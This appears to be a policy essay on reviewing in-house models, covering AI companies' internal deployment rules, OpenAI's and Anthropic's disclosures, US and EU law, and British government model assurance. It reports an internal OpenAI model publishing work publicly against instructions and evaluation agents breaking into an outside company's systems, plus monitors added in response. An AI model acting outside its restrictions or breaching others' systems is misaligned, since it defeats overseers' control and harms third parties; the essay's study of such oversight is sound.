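Aviation and nuclear power are useful comparisons for AI companies' use of their own unreleased models, because regulators in both industries treat testing as something that can itself hurt the public. An American aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from the aviation regulator before it flies a new design, even if it never sells one, and the test flights must stay within a designated area. A nuclear test reactor needs a permit before construction and a licence before operation. The aviation comparison is less useful for deciding what to test, because engineers know much more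 about why aircraft crash than anyone knows about how an advanced AI model might fail.

Stix and colleagues propose safeguards similar to those an ordinary office needs. The company would test a model before internal use and give each team only the access it needs, so security researchers might have full access and sales staff none. A technical team would monitor use, and a separate board would make the final decision on internal deployment. The board could review usage daily, audit permissions and ask for outside assessments. It might be independent of the company or even part of a government agency, which would make its review much closer to independent than one by a committee of the model's developers. Selected officials would receive the test results and the company's written case for the model's safety, and would help prepare emergency plans.

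### Speed, secrecy and cost

Developers change internal models often, so repeating every test after every change would leave little time for other work. Kwon and Casper also warn that applying rules too early could burden legitimate research. METR's proposal partly avoids this problem because it would require tests before widespread use but not before every experiment. A company could test again whenever it gave the model an important new permission, such as starting training runs.

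Small changes to a model can still add up. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then trains further every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change seemed worth reporting. Retesting the system on a fixed date would catch the combined change.

A company that spends three weeks testing may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. This is a good reason to impose the same duty on all large developers, although a national law can't fully solve the problem if the competitor is abroad.

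The need for secrecy is a more serious obstacle to disclosure. METR concedes that transparency can reduce security, since thieves are less likely to target a model they don't know exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that disclosure could reveal a company's research strategy or help people evade its safeguards. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal use, its competitors might speed up too.

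They would therefore have companies publish summaries and share the details confidentially with regulators or outside experts. Some of their questions have short, informative answers. Two examples are how long the model usually works without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Stix and colleagues would also have companies tell the public only in general terms how they govern their internal models.

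Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it gives a company less reason to reveal an embarrassing practice. Charnock and colleagues reply that finding problems early is in the company's interest. It does serve the company as a whole, but perhaps not the team whose project would stop. JPMorgan's London office had a similar conflict of interest over its risk model.

The weakest objection seems to be that the tests are too burdensome. The most demanding ones need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably, but Charnock and colleagues propose running theirs only after a major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Since large developers already report similar results when they release a model, much of the change would be in the timing.

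### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model sometimes acted outside its restrictions. Once, it published its work on a public website despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work, but other people had already seen and used it.

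OpenAI paused internal access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a person has looked at it. In trials on a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, on 20 July, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

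This supports METR's view that internal use carries risks but also shows the limits of earlier testing. OpenAI's existing tests missed these failures, so running the same tests sooner would not have helped. Limited use under close monitoring revealed the failures. OpenAI presents this as a reason to introduce models gradually, and it is a fair argument for letting a few people use a model before the whole company does.

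The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI did not report what share of misbehavior the safeguards caught, and it tested them on cases where it already knew the model had misbehaved. Better evidence would come from new cases chosen by someone who had not designed the safeguards, as with the grants office's hidden test set.

OpenAI had publicised the same model's success on a mathematical problem about two months before it disclosed the pause, so outsiders heard about the model's abilities before they heard about its failures.

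In a more serious incident in July, agents in one of OpenAI's pre-release cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and reduced standing access rights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also kept a significant number of training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to safer environments. Several of these measures are standard applications of least privilege and isolation.

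### Anthropic's self-rated index

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how far it has automated its own research. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings behind these figures.

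An in-house model was therefore producing analysis that could affect judgements about risk. If the index rises quickly, the company's managers may strengthen safeguards or slow down, and governments may intervene. These responses may come too late if the rating model gives Claude too little credit, while too much credit may make the company look more advanced than it is.

The February figure of about 1% is a rough check on how much work the rating model wrongly credits to Claude. It includes any such mistakes, so they affected at most about 1% of the work that month. If the same model rated similar work in the same way in August, wrongly credited work could hardly explain a rise to 26%. The comparison would be less convincing if Anthropic had changed the rating model. It would also be less convincing if the work had changed, because it is harder to tell who led a month-long project than who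 wrote a short program.

Anthropic could settle much of this by asking outside experts to rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings. If they rated 300 pieces and found that Claude led 26% of them, the true share would probably be between 21% and 31%. The experts would also need to agree on what "leads" means, because a larger sample would not fix a vague definition.

### What the laws require, and when

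California and New York have laws that expressly cover internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

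The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers of the most capable models comply with the AI Act. Its duties bind the companies that sign it.

| Rule | Before internal use | While only staff use the model | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for reviewing catastrophic risks and safeguards before "extensive" internal use | Send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a report on the model, with summaries of the risk assessments |
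| RAISE Act | The same, and file a statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts | Send similar summaries; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Publish a similar report |
| EU code | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, using the company's own framework | Report serious incidents; reassess when the model changes materially | Give regulators a detailed report on the model |

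Both state laws require the framework to cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, explains that under SB 53 a company must also say why it considers its safeguards adequate. But the company doesn't need anyone's permission to start using the model.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, lets 2,000 employees use it a week later and releases it in September. California's officials might receive a confidential summary in June, but the public report would not be due until September, after almost six months of internal use. If the developer never released the model, it would never have to publish the report.

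Neither state defines "extensive" use. Use by two thousand employees would presumably qualify, but use by twenty researchers who run the model day and night to produce training data might not, although their work could have a greater effect on the next model.

The states also differ over the three-month schedule. The text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule" and notify the state. According to the bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state must agree to any other schedule, which gives officials more power to stop a developer from postponing its summaries.

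SB 53's incident rules would miss many early warnings. Apart from incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, the law requires a report only when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that publishes a document against instructions probably falls well short of that. To learn about failures before they become disasters, a state would need a lower threshold, at least for confidential reports.

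It is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). The Act's "own use" wording applies to AI systems, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper point to Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On that reading, most working internal models would be covered.

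However, recitals explain a law but are not binding, as Stix and colleagues themselves point out when they discuss a different recital. Even if the Act applies, the code requires the most detailed report only when the developer places the model on the market. That report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. Regulators would find this information more useful before the company had used the model to help build its successor.

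### Audits and outside evaluators

Developers supply the summaries that California and New York receive, and Kwon and Casper note that neither law provides an independent way to verify them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final RAISE Act dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts. California does protect some employees who report catastrophic risks.

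Illinois has gone further by providing for audits, but they don't start until 2028. An audit can show whether a company followed its own procedures, but it protects people less if it comes after staff have used a model for months. Auditors should therefore also check whether the company made its decisions about internal use before that use began.

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The accord has no legal force, and none of these commitments is itself a test that a model must pass before employees use it. A board committee could still require such a test, unless it is too weak to do more than approve what managers propose.

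Outside evaluators working inside an AI company could examine a model during training or before staff began to use it, without waiting for a quarterly summary. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to allowing this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Charnock and colleagues report that in an earlier exercise, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and discovered several new weaknesses. Embedded evaluators might find similar problems.

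Whether the pledges work will depend on their terms. Evaluators need access to the models that staff use, including the helpful-only versions. They also need a way to report serious problems outside the company and some means of delaying internal use. If the company could ignore their findings or end their access at will, they would have the expertise for effective challenge but not the independence or standing.

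## Reviewing an in-house model from start to finish

An organisation doesn't buy its in-house models and may never release them, so it can't rely on a purchase or release to start the review. The best trigger is the first time a model's output informs a real decision, whoever built the model. At the grants office, that was the first time a caseworker opened one file before another because of the model's score.

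Real use doesn't include tests on closed claims or silent trials, in which the model scores live claims but nobody handling them sees the results. Analysts can therefore experiment freely, but they may not notice when real use begins, so the duty to report it should fall on the manager whose staff use the output. It also helps to tell caseworkers not to act on any score without a number in the office's inventory.

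### The West Coast franchise

In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport held a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. The winning company would have little capital of its own and might go bust, so the department could require its parent company to promise it a loan. Officials calculated the size of the loan with a model that the department had built for a different task, setting how an operator's payments to the government would vary with the national economy. The model simulated 500 economic scenarios.

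The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) found that the project team knew early on that the model was not designed to size loans, but thought the department was unlikely to be able to build another in time. The inquiry could not establish exactly when, or at what level, someone decided to reuse it. The model gave its results in 2010 prices, but officials read them as future cash sums, which understated the loans by nearly 50%. The model also assumed a weaker link between the economy and fare revenue than the department's guidance to bidders did. Under the guidance's assumption, the loans would have left a default risk of about 30%, against the department's target of 4.4%. Officials recalled some internal review of the model, but the inquiry found no record of an audit.

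Correcting the model would not have been enough, because in June a committee of senior officials set the bidders' loans using its own judgement instead of the published method, at £190 million for First and £40 million for Virgin. A second committee and the minister later received papers wrongly stating that the figures came from the 500 scenarios. The department named First as the winner on 15 August and cancelled the competition on 3 October. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* concluded that none of the department's lines of defence had worked effectively.

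### The Macpherson review and the Aqua Book

That October the heads of the civil service asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to examine how departments checked their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), his report, counted just under 500 "business-critical" models, broadly those that drive important spending or plans, or whose errors could do serious damage. The developers or their peers had checked all of them, but only about a third had been audited.

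Macpherson recommended that each model have one named senior owner throughout its life. The owner signs to confirm that the checks were appropriate, that users understand the model's limits, and that the output is suitable for how they use it. An owner who can't sign should not let anyone use the model. When someone uses the model for a new purpose, the owner must confirm again that it is suitable. In the West Coast competition, this rule would at least have forced someone to sign for the model's reuse.

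The review led to *The Aqua Book* (HM Treasury, 2015), a guide to producing reliable analysis. UKHSA, Britain's public health agency, lists three roles from the guide. The commissioner asks for the analysis and explains its purpose, the analyst does the work, and the assurer checks it. The current edition, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), adds an approver, who scrutinises the work of the analyst and the assurer. One person may hold several roles on a quick job, but nobody may be both analyst and assurer.

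The book covers any analysis that government uses to make decisions, including in-house models. But it assumes that the work starts with a commissioner. If an analyst writes a formula unasked and a colleague starts using it, nobody has commissioned the work. If use triggers the review, the manager who first relies on the output becomes the commissioner.

Departments did not always follow the first edition. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on 17 departments' registers and studied 12 models closely. Not all of the 12 met their own department's standards, although all 12 had been signed off. At the Department for Work and Pensions, the second reviewer always worked in the same team as the model's analysts, as was the case for most of the models studied at the tax and education departments. In a separate audit of one department's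 accounts, the auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that only the modelling teams had checked. The department corrected both errors before publishing its accounts.

Twelve models are too few to show how common these problems were among the 962, and the audit came three years before the current edition. But the current edition still lets the degree of separation between analyst and assurer vary, so a department could probably comply by using an assurer from the analyst's own team. For a model that affects people's income, the grants office should require a reviewer who has a different line manager from the analyst.

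### Eight steps

The procedure below draws heavily on the British guidance but starts with how the model is used. Each step involves a choice and can become a formality.

| Step | What to choose | Sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Intake form | Whether the manager who uses the output or the builder fills it in | "Known limits" is always blank |
| Ranking | Who proposes the rank, and who settles disputes | No model ever ranks high, or many fall just below a threshold |
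| Named reviewer | A colleague from another team, someone from another organisation, or a paid expert | The same two people always review each other's models |
| Evidence file | How much to record about the data, assumptions, tests and code | Only the builder can reproduce last month's results from it |
| Early use | Whether to forbid use until sign-off or allow limited use until a fixed date | Managers keep extending the date |
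| Sign-off | Whether to approve, approve with conditions, send back or stop | Every model passes without conditions |
| Expiry date | Whether the software stops the model on that date or someone gets a reminder | Renewals rely on last year's test results |
| Reopening | Whether to rely on automatic alarms, reports from staff, or both | The model has changed several times, but nobody has reviewed it again |

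The form should fit on one page. Most of the answers will already be in the inventory, but the form also covers how many people the output affects, what happens to them if it is wrong, and the model's known limits. The manager should fill it in and ask the builder about the data. For a low-ranked model, the reviewer can read the form, ask a few questions, confirm the rank and set an expiry date, all in half a day.

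Early use is often reasonable, but someone has to record what the office has not yet checked. The Government Analysis Function asks for this in an "assurance statement", which sets out the checks done and the known limits. A manager should be able to extend early use once, but any further extension should require approval from someone more senior.

The approver should read the reviewer's own report before signing off. In the West Coast competition, senior officials and the minister relied on the project team's papers, which wrongly described how the committee had set the loans.

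### The scoring model's review

The grants office has used its scoring model for some time, so this review is late. The manager responsible for fraud checks fills in the form. Suppose the analysts admit under "known limits" that they never tested the model separately on self-employed claimants. The model ranks high and gets a full review of 15 days.

The analysts can't review the model, and neither can anyone who reports to their manager, so the office borrows a statistician from another agency. The head of the office states in writing that the office will stop using the score in three months unless the statistician's report is in and the approver has signed. This gives the statistician authority she would otherwise lack as an outsider. The statistician might spend two days reading the evidence file and rerunning the model, three examining what the analysts counted as fraud in past data,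 four testing the model on a later year's claims, three comparing groups of claimants, and three writing her report and discussing it with the analysts.

The manager has to decide what to do with the score in the meantime. In three months the model flags about 731 claims, of which about 112 are fraudulent and 619 honest. The office would probably miss many of those frauds if it switched the model off, but caseworkers might treat the honest claimants as suspects if nothing changed. The manager therefore lets caseworkers use the score to choose which files to open, but not as a reason to suspend a payment.

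The statistician reproduces the model's results from the file and confirms that about 15% of the claims it flags turn out to be fraudulent. She can't confirm that it catches 90% of frauds, because nobody has investigated a sample of unflagged claims.

The approver is a deputy head of the office whose own performance doesn't depend on fraud savings. She approves the model for 12 months, with these conditions:

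- Caseworkers use the score only to choose files, and their page says that about 3 in 20 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent.
- A second caseworker looks at every flagged claim from a self-employed person until the analysts have tested the model on such claims.
- Caseworkers investigate 300 unflagged claims during the year, chosen at random.
- Nobody in the office says that the model catches 90% of frauds unless there is evidence for it.
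- Within a month, the manager decides whether to adopt the stricter threshold, which would flag 845 claims a year instead of 2,925 but miss 100 more frauds, and records the reasons.

A sample of 300 can reveal only a very bad failure. A sample large enough to confirm the 90% figure would take far more of the caseworkers' time, so the approver accepts that the figure may stay unconfirmed.

The Government Analysis Function also recommends that public bodies publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year. They may leave out a model if knowing about it might change people's behaviour, which is a concern with a fraud score. The grants office could reasonably publish the model's name, its purpose and the share of flags that prove right, while keeping the scoring factors private.

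The British guidance suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the model. The office sets its software to turn off the score after 12 months unless the approver has signed again. The review reopens earlier if the analysts retrain the model, the grant rules change, or another team wants to use the score, for example to decide which claimants to interview. It also reopens if the model flags more than 300 claims in a month. The model normally flags about 244 a month, and chance alone would rarely move that by more than about 30. The office can count flags immediately, but learning which were right may take months.

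Even an organisation committed to quality assurance can miss serious errors. The Department for Education developed the tool that British public bodies can use to rate their own quality assurance, yet it made an error in calculating schools' funding allocations for 2024–25. It then investigated why its checks had missed the error, and commissioned and published an outside review. The grants office should do the same if its score goes badly wrong, because the fault may lie in the review procedure as well as the model.

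### What the reviews cost

Suppose a larger organisation has 60 in-house models and reviews each of them once a year:

| Rank | Models | Days per review | Days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 15 | 90 |
| Medium | 18 | 4 | 72 |
| Low | 36 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Total | 60 | | 180 |

A full review of every model would take 900 days, or about four full-time reviewers at 220 working days a year. The ranked system needs less than one. These figures exclude the time builders spend on their evidence files and other staff spend on checks. At an hour each, checking the 300 unflagged claims in the grants office's sample would take one caseworker about eight weeks.

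The total depends mostly on how many models rank high. If cautious managers moved half of the medium-ranked models into the high-ranked group, the total would rise to 279 days. Reviewing low-ranked models only every three years would save just 12 days a year, which is too little to justify losing track of them.

The saving is worthwhile only if the ranking is right. To test the ranking, the organisation can pick two low-ranked models at random each year and give them the full review, which adds 29 days. If either turns out to affect people's income, the organisation should check the other low rankings too.

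### Objections to reviewing in-house models

Many analysts will worry, with reason, that review delays useful work, particularly if one reviewer has a queue. If all six high-ranked models arrived together, the last would wait 75 working days for its review to begin. Limited early use solves much of this problem, because caseworkers can benefit from a model while someone reviews it. Skipping checks can also lose more time than it saves. The Laidlaw inquiry found that pressure to finish the West Coast competition on time took priority over its quality, and the department had to cancel the competition anyway.

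A review can also reduce work. If a caseworker spends half an hour on each flagged file, the stricter threshold would save the grants office 1,040 hours a year. The manager may still reject it because it would miss 100 more frauds, but without a review the office might never have considered the option.

Another objection is that only the builders understand the model. This is often true at first, and an outsider may miss a subtle mistake that a builder would spot. But if nobody else can understand the model, the office also has a problem when the builders leave. Departments told the National Audit Office that gaps in documentation made independent review difficult. The Department for Work and Pensions rebuilt some of its models in more widely used software so that more of its staff could support them.

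A reviewer can also compare a model's flags with what caseworkers later found without understanding every line of code. To check the assumptions, the grants office could pair the statistician with an experienced caseworker, who knows why an honest person might change bank accounts. The analysts should answer the reviewers' questions but not choose the test cases.

Small organisations may have nobody suitable to review a model. The tax department has a small team that reviews models from across the department, but an office with 400 staff probably can't justify one. It could exchange reviewers with another agency, though each might go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment. It could also use reviewers from universities or contractors. In Britain, the Government Actuary's Department can review models across the public sector, according to its *How we wrote the AQuA book* (2025).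 The business department commissioned it to audit a model of expected losses on three loan guarantee schemes.

The grants office's scoring model needs about 15 days of outside review a year. If the office can't find or afford a reviewer, it should use something easier to check, such as the rule that sends every claim with a bank account less than a month old to a caseworker. That rule also needs a review, but a competent colleague from another team could do most of it in a day or two.
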